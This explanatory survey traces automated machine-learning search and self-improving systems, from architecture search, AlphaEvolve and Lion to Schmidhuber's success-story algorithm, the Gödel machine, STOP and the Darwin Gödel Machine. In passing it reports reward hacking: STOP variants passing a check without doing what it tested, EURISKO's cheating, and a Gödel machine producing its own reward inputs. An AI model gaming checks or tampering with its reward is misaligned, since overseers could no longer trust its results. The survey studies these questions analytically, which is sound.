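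The search trained 12,800 networks over about four weeks on 800 GPUs, or roughly 22,000 GPU-days. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, 0.09 percentage points less than the best earlier network of a similar type. Later methods needed far less computation, mainly because they stopped training poor candidates early or let all candidates share one set of weights.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much of the success of architecture search came from the search methods. They picked designs at random and stopped training the poor ones early. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On a text-prediction benchmark, random search scored 56.4 and ENAS 56.3 (lower is better). Another method, DARTS, still beat random search, but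 by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent conference papers and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Random search works well when good designs are common. If 1% of the designs in a space are excellent, 300 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one. One of the spaces in these experiments consisted of small repeating cells for a recurrent network, each with eight nodes. Each node took its input from an earlier node and applied one of four standard functions. That allows about 2.6 billion cells, but people had already chosen the functions, the number of nodes and the way the cells fit together.

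In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2020), Antoine Yang and colleagues found that many search methods barely beat the average architecture in their own search space, and that the training recipe affected accuracy more than the architecture did. The people who set up the searches chose both the search space and the training recipe, so much of the credit for the early results belongs to them.

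### Starting from basic operations

Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues (2020) removed much of this human design in *AutoML-Zero*. They represented each learning algorithm as a program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions, and learned from the right answers. Each part was a list of basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. The search began with empty programs. At each step, it took a small random sample of programs, copied the best one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

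A good algorithm in this space can be as rare as one in a trillion, so 300 random picks would almost certainly include none. Evolutionary search can build on partial successes, and it rediscovered linear models trained by gradient descent and then two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. When the search ran on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, its best programs also normalized their gradients and averaged their weights over time, both known techniques. The best program classified 84.1% of new images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

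The programs also adapted to the conditions of the search. When there were few training examples, evolution added noise that worked much like dropout, a standard protection against memorising the data. When training time was short, it added a learning rate that shrank during training.

AutoML-Zero did not come close to modern machine learning. It worked with tiny images, and its language had no loops or function calls, so a deep network would have needed a very long program. The most impressive methods it discovered had also been known for decades. The experiment is good evidence that a search can find the basic methods of machine learning without copying them from people, but the computation required rises steeply with the length of the program.

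### Readable losses and optimizers

Later searches began with larger building blocks. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) evolved the loss that an agent minimises. Each candidate was a formula of up to 20 operations, scored by the reward that agents earned while training with it. To save time, the search tested candidates in harder environments only if they succeeded at CartPole, a simple pole-balancing game. One search evaluated about 20,000 formulas in 72 hours on 300 CPUs.

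With CartPole as the only environment, a search from random formulas found this loss:

(Q − (r + max Q′))²

Here Q is the agent's value for the action it took, r is the reward, and max Q′ is the highest value of any action in the next state. When the researchers added a lunar landing game, the search multiplied max Q′ by the discount factor γ. The result is temporal-difference learning, the bootstrapping rule that DQN uses. This was a smaller step than AutoML-Zero's rediscovery of backpropagation, because the search language already contained value networks, the discount factor and a maximum operation.

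Searches that started from DQN's loss found better formulas than searches from scratch. One of them, DQNReg, adds a single term:

δ² + 0.1Q

where δ is the difference between Q and its target. With the target held constant, this loss is lowest when δ is −0.05, so the agent's values settle slightly too low. That helps because DQN tends to overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher of the two estimates is 1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states.

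DQNReg matched or beat DQN in nearly all the simple environments. It also did better on four Atari games, though the search that found it had used no games with images. In Road Runner, for example, it scored 65,516, compared with 39,544 for DQN. Four games are a small sample, and the DQN scores came from an older paper. Co-Reyes and colleagues pointed out that DQNReg resembles methods that human researchers had recently proposed, and that their search covered only algorithms close to DQN.

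Lion, an optimizer from 2023, came from a similar search at Google. Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues described it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They started evolution from AdamW and simplified the winning program by hand. With w for a weight, g for its gradient, m for a running average and η for the learning rate, and leaving out a term that shrinks the weights, Lion is:

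- c = 0.9m + 0.1g
- new w = w − η · sign(c)
- new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

Suppose m is −0.1 and a gradient of 2 arrives. Then c is 0.11, so the weight moves down by η, but m changes only to −0.079. If the next gradient is 0, c is negative again and the weight moves back up. An unusual gradient can therefore set the direction of one step without changing the sign of the average. Lion also uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

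The search that found Lion took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of the TPU time used to meta-train VeLO, though the chips were different. Lion improved the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the training compute of some image generators by more than half. But its advantage over AdamW disappeared for language models trained on a very large text collection, where saving compute would have been most valuable.

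### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Random changes to programs waste a lot of effort. In the search for reinforcement learning loss functions, about 70% of the proposed formulas computed the same thing as an earlier one. Lenat had a related problem with EURISKO, where small random edits nearly always broke large blocks of code. A language model can propose larger edits that still make sense.

DeepMind used this approach in FunSearch (2023), which evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe using it on a kernel, a low-level program that carries out the matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles. Small tiles waste time moving data, while large ones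 may not fit in the chip's fast memory, and the best size depends on the shapes of the matrices.

Engineers marked the code that chose the tile sizes and supplied a function to measure the kernel's running time on real TPUs. AlphaEvolve then repeated this cycle:

1. The controller picks a parent program from a database, along with other programs for inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and instructions.
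3. A Gemini model writes an edit, which consists of a passage to find and its replacement.
4. The controller applies the edit, and evaluators run and score the new program. They can begin with easy tests, so that bad programs drop out early.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, which favours good programs but keeps a variety of them.

The edits changed only how the kernel divided its work, so they could not make its answers wrong. Half of the matrix shapes guided the search and the other half tested the result. The new code made the kernel 23% faster on average than the version written by experts, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

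These two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%, so larger savings have to come from other parts of the system.

AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it made a kernel for running Transformers 32% faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, but the chip design software found the same improvement independently.

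Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the efficiency gains impressive in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He also complained that DeepMind had not disclosed how much human time and computing its results took, or how many attempts failed. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how soon a search saves more resources than it used. For Gemini this probably happens very quickly, since 1% of an enormous training run is a lot of computing.

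The saving in labour may matter more than the saving in computing. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut engineering work on the kernel from several months to days. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives a smaller reduction, from weeks to days.

### What 1% per generation adds up to

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and speeds up Gemini's training, which forms a loop. If each generation of Gemini cut the cost of training its successor by 1%, ten generations would cut it by a total of 9.6% (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), and halving it would take 69 generations.

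This is compound growth at a constant rate. An explosion would require each saving to make the next one larger or bring it sooner. If AlphaEvolve's percentage saving rose in inverse proportion to the cost of training, the second saving would be about 1.01% instead of 1%, and the total after ten generations would be 10.0% instead of 9.6%. After 50 generations, the gap would widen to 50% versus 39.5%. But with a new generation every six months, that would take 25 years, and engineers would have to keep finding slow code to improve.

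As with learned optimizers, training that uses less computing doesn't improve the system that found the savings unless they go into building a better version of it. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, but 1% more computing would improve a model very little. They describe the gains as "moderate" and say that months pass before one version can improve the next.

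The AlphaEvolve paper also suggests a more direct route, which is to train the next Gemini models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current ones. This would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. The gain could be much larger than 1%, but the team had not tried it.

AlphaEvolve can already modify one part of its own search. The language model writes instructions for its own prompts, and these evolve in a separate database. Results on a matrix multiplication problem got worse when the researchers turned this feature off. The evaluation function, the selection procedure and, within a run, the model's weights stay fixed.

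### Newer results

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The system found better rules in two days for deciding which data a chip keeps in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. The largest training gains came from outside Google. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of molecular forces train about four times as fast.

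These gains are far larger than 1%, perhaps because fewer specialists had already optimised the code. They may also be hard to repeat. Doubling a model's speed once equals about 69 successive gains of 1%, but it removes the inefficiencies that are easiest to fix. Many more organisations can now look for such gains, because AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026, according to an updated post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

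*CodeEvolve* (2025), one of the open-source alternatives to AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. DeepMind has moved towards teams of agents and stricter acceptance tests. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combined agent teams with formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that an algorithm is correct.

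### The random-search criticism returns

Newer work on code evolution has prompted an argument much like the one over neural architecture search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. The first simple method, which asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score, did so on six.

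The formulation of the problem made a bigger difference than the choice of method. For one problem, in which lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the comparison matched that. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

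These experiments don't show that evolution is useless, because they included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem and $20 is a small budget. On a sphere-packing problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fit 593 spheres, while the simple methods reached only 438. Novikov and colleagues also got worse results on this problem when they gave the model the same initial program every time. Selection seems to matter most when a solution has to build on many earlier steps.

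Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. The researchers also took 15 programs from midway through runs on mathematical problems and tuned their settings with a standard method, using only 24 trials each. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the entire run, which suggests that on these problems evolution's later steps were mostly an inefficient way to tune settings.

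The systems also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The same repetition appeared in EvoX, one of the four systems, which changes its own search strategy as it runs and is therefore closer to a self-referential learner than AlphaEvolve is.

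## The success-story algorithm and the Gödel machine

AlphaEvolve can run two programs on the same problem and keep the better one. That comparison is often impossible for a system that changes itself while it works. Such a system has a single continuous run in which conditions keep changing, and every test uses up time in which it could be earning reward. A change may also help only by making later changes better. Schmidhuber proposed two acceptance tests for such systems. The success-story algorithm, from 1994 to 1997, keeps a change for as long as the measured rate of reward since the change is higher than it was before. The Gödel machine, from 2003, makes a change only after proving that it is worthwhile.

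### Undoing changes that do not pay

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, treated learning as one more action that takes time. Their learner has a policy, a set of adjustable numbers that determine its actions, and some of those actions change the policy. The system keeps what it needs to reverse these changes on a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest item first. It works as follows:

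1. Before an action changes the policy, the system saves the old values on the stack.
2. At intervals, it calculates the average reward per time step since the latest checkpoint on the stack. It compares this with the average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start of its life if there is no earlier one.
3. If the more recent average is not higher, the system removes the latest checkpoint, restores the policy it had then, and returns to step 2.
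4. Otherwise it saves the current time and total reward as a new checkpoint and carries on.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and t₁ to tₖ the checkpoints that survive. The procedure guarantees that:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

Each surviving checkpoint therefore marks the start of a lasting rise in the rate of reward, measured up to the present.

For example, suppose the total reward at time 100 is 50, an average of 0.5 per step. The system made changes at two checkpoints, one at time 60, when the total was 24, and one at time 80, when it was 40. It has earned 26 in the 40 steps since time 60, or 0.65 per step, but only 10 in the 20 steps since time 80, or 0.5 per step. Because 0.5 is not higher than 0.65, the system undoes the change from time 80. It then compares 0.65 with the lifetime average of 0.5 and keeps the change from time 60.

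The algorithm can later undo any change it has kept. If the system earned only 20 more by time 200, its average since time 60 would be 0.33, below the new lifetime average of 0.35, and it would undo that change too. It would do so even if the change was still useful and the average had fallen because the tasks became harder. The algorithm has only one history to learn from, so it cannot separate the effect of a change from everything else that happened afterwards.

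The timing of the checks also matters. Suppose the change at time 60 had at first reduced the reward to 0.2 per step, but had made possible a second change at time 80 that raised it to 1.1 per step. The total at time 100 would again be 50. A check at time 80 would have undone the first change before the second could be made. Without that check, both changes would survive at time 100, because the reward since time 60 would have averaged 0.65 per step. A useless change made between the same two checks would survive as well. Schmidhuber and colleagues let the policy influence when the checks take place, so the system could in principle learn how long to wait.

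### What the experiments found

The first experiments used universal search, a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It assigns each program a probability, usually the product of the probabilities of its instructions, and gives the program running time in proportion to it. The search runs in phases, each allowing every program twice as much time as the last, so programs that never finish cannot block the others.

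Schmidhuber and colleagues tested universal search in a maze with 952 open squares, where the agent could sense only whether the way ahead and the squares to its left and right were free. After about 97 million steps, the search found a four-instruction program for the shortest path, which was 127 steps long. The program had the agent move forward to the fifth opening on the left and turn left, six times in all. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to solve the maze within a billion steps with similarly limited input. When it could observe its exact position, it needed only about 695,000 steps.

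An adaptive version of the search raised the probability of each instruction in a successful program. To test whether the success-story algorithm would improve this version, the researchers gave it a smaller maze with four goals, then added three harder goals in stages. Each stage lasted ten rounds. In some runs the probabilities carried over between stages, and in others they went back to their starting values. These are the total numbers of steps, using the best learning rate for each method:

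| Method | Probabilities reset at each stage | Probabilities carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search alone | 1.67 million | 1.82 million |
| With the success-story algorithm | 1.05 million | 0.87 million |

Experience from earlier stages helped when the success-story algorithm was used, but did more harm than good without it. Plain universal search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once.

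Experience with one goal could make the next harder to solve. The shortest solution for the fifth goal ended with a turn, while the solution for the sixth needed a jump back to an earlier instruction. Success at the fifth goal made turns so likely that the search had trouble finding the jump. As time passed without enough reward, the success-story algorithm undid some of the earlier changes, and jumps became likely enough again. By the end of the runs that carried probabilities over, it had kept 63 changes, compared with 996 for adaptive search alone. It worked with every learning rate tested, whereas adaptive search alone failed with large ones.

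In these mazes, a fixed formula adjusted the probabilities. For another experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues built a self-referential learner whose policy assigned probabilities to seven instructions. Four did arithmetic or copied numbers, and one returned to the start of the program. Another raised the probability of a chosen instruction at a chosen place by 15%, and the last ended a series of self-changes and delayed the next check. The system could therefore change how likely it was to make further changes and what kind they were likely to be.

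The system had to learn to calculate x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. After about 100 million trials it could calculate the eighth power almost perfectly. It had made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 survived. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would have needed 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many.

That comparison provides little evidence about self-modification, because random search had to find the whole program at once. The learner could build it up gradually, since each of the last three tasks required only one more multiplication than the task before. A fixed learning rule trained on the same sequence of tasks would have been a better baseline, but the researchers did not report one.

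The researchers plotted how often the system used its self-changing instruction. The frequency rose sharply early in the run and fell near the end, which they interpreted as the system learning when there was something to learn. A simpler explanation for the fall is that the finished program contains no self-changing instructions and leaves little room for them to run. The researchers conceded that it was hard to tell how far the system had used self-modification to get better at self-modification.

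The most demanding test involved two agents in a simulated world of 600 by 500 pixels. One agent had to fetch a key and open a door for the other, which then had to fetch a second key to open the way to the goal. At first, an agent reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter, while several versions of Q-learning could not solve the task. This result, an average of four runs, is good evidence that the method could handle long delays between actions and rewards. Schmidhuber and colleagues did not guarantee how fast a system would improve, and noted that the method makes little sense where rewards keep falling whatever the learner does.

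### From tests to proofs

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* states that earlier attempts to adapt universal search were heuristic and "prone to overfitting". Its method, OOPS, stores successful programs unchanged in protected memory. New programs can call them or edit copies of them. OOPS spends half its time building on the most recent solution and half on fresh attempts, so old solutions can never slow it down much. Schmidhuber reports in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* that OOPS learned a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

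OOPS relies on being able to test each program. This works for puzzles but not for a policy meant to earn reward over a whole lifetime, because fully testing one such policy would use up the lifetime. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) therefore proposed replacing slow tests with faster proofs of their outcomes. He named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to their own provability.

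A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any existing method, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms, which are statements that it takes as true without proof. They cover:

- **The hardware:** how each instruction changes the contents of memory.
- **Rewards and costs:** for example, that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives.
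- **The environment:** what the designers know about how inputs depend on the machine's earlier outputs.
- **The initial software:** the exact code of the problem solver and the proof searcher.
- **The utility function:** the quantity to maximise, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The axioms also include the standard rules of arithmetic and probability. The machine can store a complete description of its own software without circularity, just as an ordinary program can print its own code.

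The searcher tries out short programs called proof techniques. A proof technique can add an axiom to a proof, derive a new line from earlier ones, or record the observed contents of memory as a fact. It can also propose a replacement program. None of its instructions can add an invalid line, so every finished proof is correct relative to the axioms. The search ends when a proof technique derives the target theorem:

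u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

Here u is the utility function, and switching means running the replacement program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because the final check takes time.

Schmidhuber gives a simple case in which such a proof would be short. The initial problem solver must complete a very long preparation phase before it acts, but the machine could earn a reward at every step by pressing a lever. If the axioms describe the lever, it is easy to prove that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever instead.

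*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) added that the Gödel machine's hardware could be a recurrent neural network, with the initial software stored as a pattern of activations. This would be an extreme form of learning inside a fixed network, in which the activations would hold a program that could rewrite itself completely.

### Why there are no local maxima

Many search methods get stuck at a local maximum, which no small change improves. Schmidhuber gave a short proof that a Gödel machine's self-changes are globally optimal in a particular sense. If the machine does not switch, it continues to search, so the right-hand side of the target theorem, which is the value of not switching, includes the value of every better replacement the searcher would later find.

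Suppose switching to program A now is worth 100. If the machine waited, it would find program B, worth 120 after accounting for the delay. The target theorem for A is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. If finding B took so long that waiting was worth only 90, switching to A would be better. A might also be worth more than 120 if it kept the proof searcher running, because the machine could then benefit from A immediately and still switch to B later.

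This optimality is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. With a slow searcher, it may be optimal to accept a poor replacement because a good one would take too long to find. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they wrongly state that a certain input brings a reward, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful change.

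The proof must also account for all the later self-changes that a switch would make possible. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta-levels into one. The success-story algorithm also counts a change's effects on later learning, but it measures them afterwards, whereas a Gödel machine has to predict them.

The same requirement protects the utility function. A Gödel machine could replace it only after proving that the replacement was worth more by the current function, so it could not adopt a new one just because it came with enormous rewards. This would rule out some of the cheating that Lenat found in EURISKO. But it would not protect the reward signal. If the utility function adds up reward inputs, and the machine can prove that it can produce those inputs itself, then doing so counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one action brings the most reward,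 the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### The cost of finding the first proof

The initial proof searcher is a form of universal search. If a proof technique w has probability P(w) and needs f steps to produce its proof, the search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) is constant because it stays the same as the problems get harder. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that standard the searcher is as fast as the best proof technique.

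In practice, the constant can make the search too slow to use. The program that solved the large maze ran for 127 steps but took 97 million steps to find, because its probability was about one in 3.8 million. If a language has ten equally likely instructions, a particular proof technique of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the constant is 10²⁰. If the technique needs a million steps to run, the search takes about 10²⁶ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about three billion years, and each additional instruction would multiply that time by ten.

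AIXI(t,l), an earlier design by Marcus Hutter, has similar costs. It approximates AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI(t,l) works in two stages:

1. Before it acts, it goes through all proofs up to a given length. It keeps the programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate their own future reward.
2. At every step of its life, it runs all of these programs for up to t steps each and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate.

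There can be up to 2ˡ such programs. With a limit of just 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ programs to run before each action.

Schmidhuber argues that universal search and AIXI(t,l) can never reduce their enormous constants, because nothing in them can change the search procedure. A Gödel machine has an advantage in principle because it could replace its searcher with a faster one, but the original slow searcher has to find the first proof that such a change is useful. He suggests adding useful theorems to the axioms in advance but doesn't specify which ones. A searcher that assigned higher probabilities to the correct instructions would also help. Raising the probability of each from one tenth to one half would reduce the constant for 20 instructions from 10²⁰ to about a million.

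### Useful changes that cannot be proved

Even with faster proof search, a Gödel machine could miss real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some improvements may have no proof. Others may have proofs that are too long to find in time. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

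This reply is weak because people regularly adopt unproved improvements. Researchers chose Adam, Muon and the Transformer because they worked well in experiments, without a proof that they would increase future performance, so a machine that required such a proof would have rejected all three.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, measured how much more evidence a proof can require than a statistical test. In Lu's simulations, a learner learned a yes-or-no rule from a teacher who always gave the right answer. Under the statistical test, the learner dismissed the teacher once fresh examples indicated an error rate of at most 2%. Under a stricter test, it waited until the examples logically determined the answer to every possible input. When 99% of the inputs came from a limited subset, the learner dismissed the teacher in 91% of 600 trials under the statistical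 test and in only 5% under the strict test. The statistical test never exceeded its 2% error limit in those trials.

The learner reached certainty in every trial when it had a set of inputs known to determine the whole rule. Lu also proved that no general procedure can supply such a set for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. If the two candidates always give the same answers, a search for an input that distinguishes them never ends. Lu stresses that this limits what a system can certify about code nobody has analysed, but does not limit practical improvement.

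A Gödel machine also needs axioms that describe its environment. These are easy to write for chess, but nobody has a complete formal description of the internet or a research laboratory. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can describe uncertainty, for instance by allowing every environment that a computer could simulate. Axioms this broad are more likely to be true than narrower ones, but they make it harder to prove that a change will help.

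### Relying on a successor's proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in 2013, which arises from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that if a system that includes arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement S could therefore prove false statements, such as 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

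This can block a Gödel machine from replacing its proof searcher:

1. The machine considers a new searcher that uses the same axioms.
2. The new searcher would make further changes whenever it proved them useful.
3. To show that the replacement is worthwhile, the machine has to show that those further changes would really be useful.
4. It cannot list them in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any change its axioms prove useful is in fact useful.
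5. Löb's theorem rules out a general guarantee of this kind.

The difficulty affects one of Schmidhuber's own examples, in which he suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher just makes later changes happen sooner, which is valuable only if those changes are good. His optimality theorem still holds, because it describes what follows once the machine has proved the target theorem, but Löb's theorem casts doubt on how often the machine could prove that target theorem.

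A change that affects only the problem solver may avoid the problem, because the same proof searcher would keep running whether or not the machine made the change. Another possible way around it is to give each successor weaker axioms, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

Designers could also keep the axioms and the proof checker fixed and vouch for them personally. Each proof would then have to cover only the change at hand, and the fixed checker would examine later changes as they arose. This gives up complete self-modification, much as Lenat did when he protected part of EURISKO's code, but the trade-off seems reasonable because the problem solver and the search strategy could still change freely.

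Schmidhuber suggests treating theorems as probably true instead of certain, because real hardware makes errors. He notes that this avoids some consistency problems, since an unexpected result does not contradict a prediction that was only likely. He does not show that this approach would let a machine rely on its successor's proofs.

### Steps towards an implementation

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with him on building a Gödel machine. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview about the project. Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system in which a program can read and edit its own code, its variables and the record of which functions are running. It can do the same to other programs, and it can disable itself but cannot crash the underlying system.

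Sleight was meant to run three modifiable programs: a solver, a searcher and a scheduler that divides time between them. It splits their work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a program has about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself on an ordinary desktop computer. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

Earlier languages had pursued the same goal with a "reflective tower", in which each interpreter (a program that runs other programs) is itself run by another interpreter above it. In theory the tower has no top, like Schmidhuber's stack of meta-levels from 1987. Sleight instead uses one interpreter and a stack of its saved states, a design Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". To move up a level, it takes a state off the stack and continues from there.

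Self-inspection poses a problem because a program that reads its own state also changes it. Sleight normally pauses a program while another part inspects it. A Gödel machine's axioms must handle the same problem, and Schmidhuber's solution was to check whether a piece of memory would stay constant while the machine read it.

In 2013, Sleight let a program rewrite itself at almost any moment, but it lacked a working proof search to show that the program should. Steunebrink was still encoding Sleight's exact rules in a form that programs running on it could reason about. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they usually reason about fixed data, while a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes the prover. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

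Steunebrink was not optimistic that someone could write a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He was also working on AERA, a system designed to grow from a small initial program. He told Muehlhauser that people might have to spend a lot of time with such systems, testing them occasionally and correcting them if necessary, much as they do with children. Nobody appears to have published a complete Gödel machine since. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, two coding agents from 2025, are named after it but use test results instead of proofs.

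## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A Gödel machine needs a fast way to find useful changes to its own code and a proof that each change will help. Language models that write code can find such changes quickly, and researchers replaced the proof with testing. A language model proposes an edit to its scaffold, the code around it, while its own weights stay frozen. The edited system then attempts a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems.

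Testing is far easier than proving, but it shows less. A benchmark score measures only how well the new version solves the test problems now. It doesn't measure the value of the later changes that version makes possible, so an agent that scores well may or may not be good at improving agents.

### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried this on a very small scaffold. Their "improver" takes a program and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a program, so it can work on its own code if it has a way to score improvers. STOP uses the quality of the programs that an improver produces:

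û(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s))

Here s is the starting program for a task, u is the function that scores it, and I(u, s) is the version that improver I returns. In each round, the current improver writes its successor:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1))

The main test task used ten-bit strings. Each string had a label showing whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions was odd or even, and some labels were wrong. A program had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, average accuracy rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used well-known search methods, such as keeping several of the best versions and developing each further.

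One improver from these runs also beat the original on five tasks not used in its development. On a set of logic puzzles, the original improver's programs scored 21.2% and the new one's scored 75.1%. On an assignment problem similar to scheduling, their scores were almost equal, at 20.6% and 22.1%.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, self-improvement made the improver worse on average. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote methods, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to a short program but ruined a long one. If a method corrupts each line with a probability of 2%, a 10-line solution stays intact 82% of the time, but a 100-line improver only 13%. The damaged improver then writes the next one, so errors can accumulate just as gains do.

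Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that an improver can get better at the test tasks without getting better at improving itself. They did not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed. Some variants also passed a check without doing what the check was meant to test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP rewrote one short program, while SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), edits the entire codebase of a working agent. It raised its success rate from 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. In each task, the agent has to change the code in a repository to solve a described problem. SICA had difficulty generating new kinds of improvement, and a poor idea early on could affect the rest of the run.

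The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, reduces that dependence on early ideas by keeping an archive of old versions. It starts with one simple agent, which consists of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or replaces whole files. A run repeats these steps 80 times:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
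2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature. It then adds the feature to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

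The second half of the selection rule makes the system more likely to pick agents with few children. If the probability were proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children, the system would pick an agent with a score of 30% and no children three times as often as one with 50% and four children. The staged tests save money on poor agents and make the scores of good ones depend less on luck. For an agent that solves half of all such tasks, luck typically shifts the score by about 6 percentage points on 60 tasks, but only 3.5 on 200.

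The test for joining the archive is therefore very lenient, and most of the selection happens when the system chooses parents. This lets the system keep changes that help only later, which the success-story algorithm can undo too early. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

DGM's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on its SWE-bench tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, as one would expect when a system picks the best of many agents by their scores on those 50 tasks.

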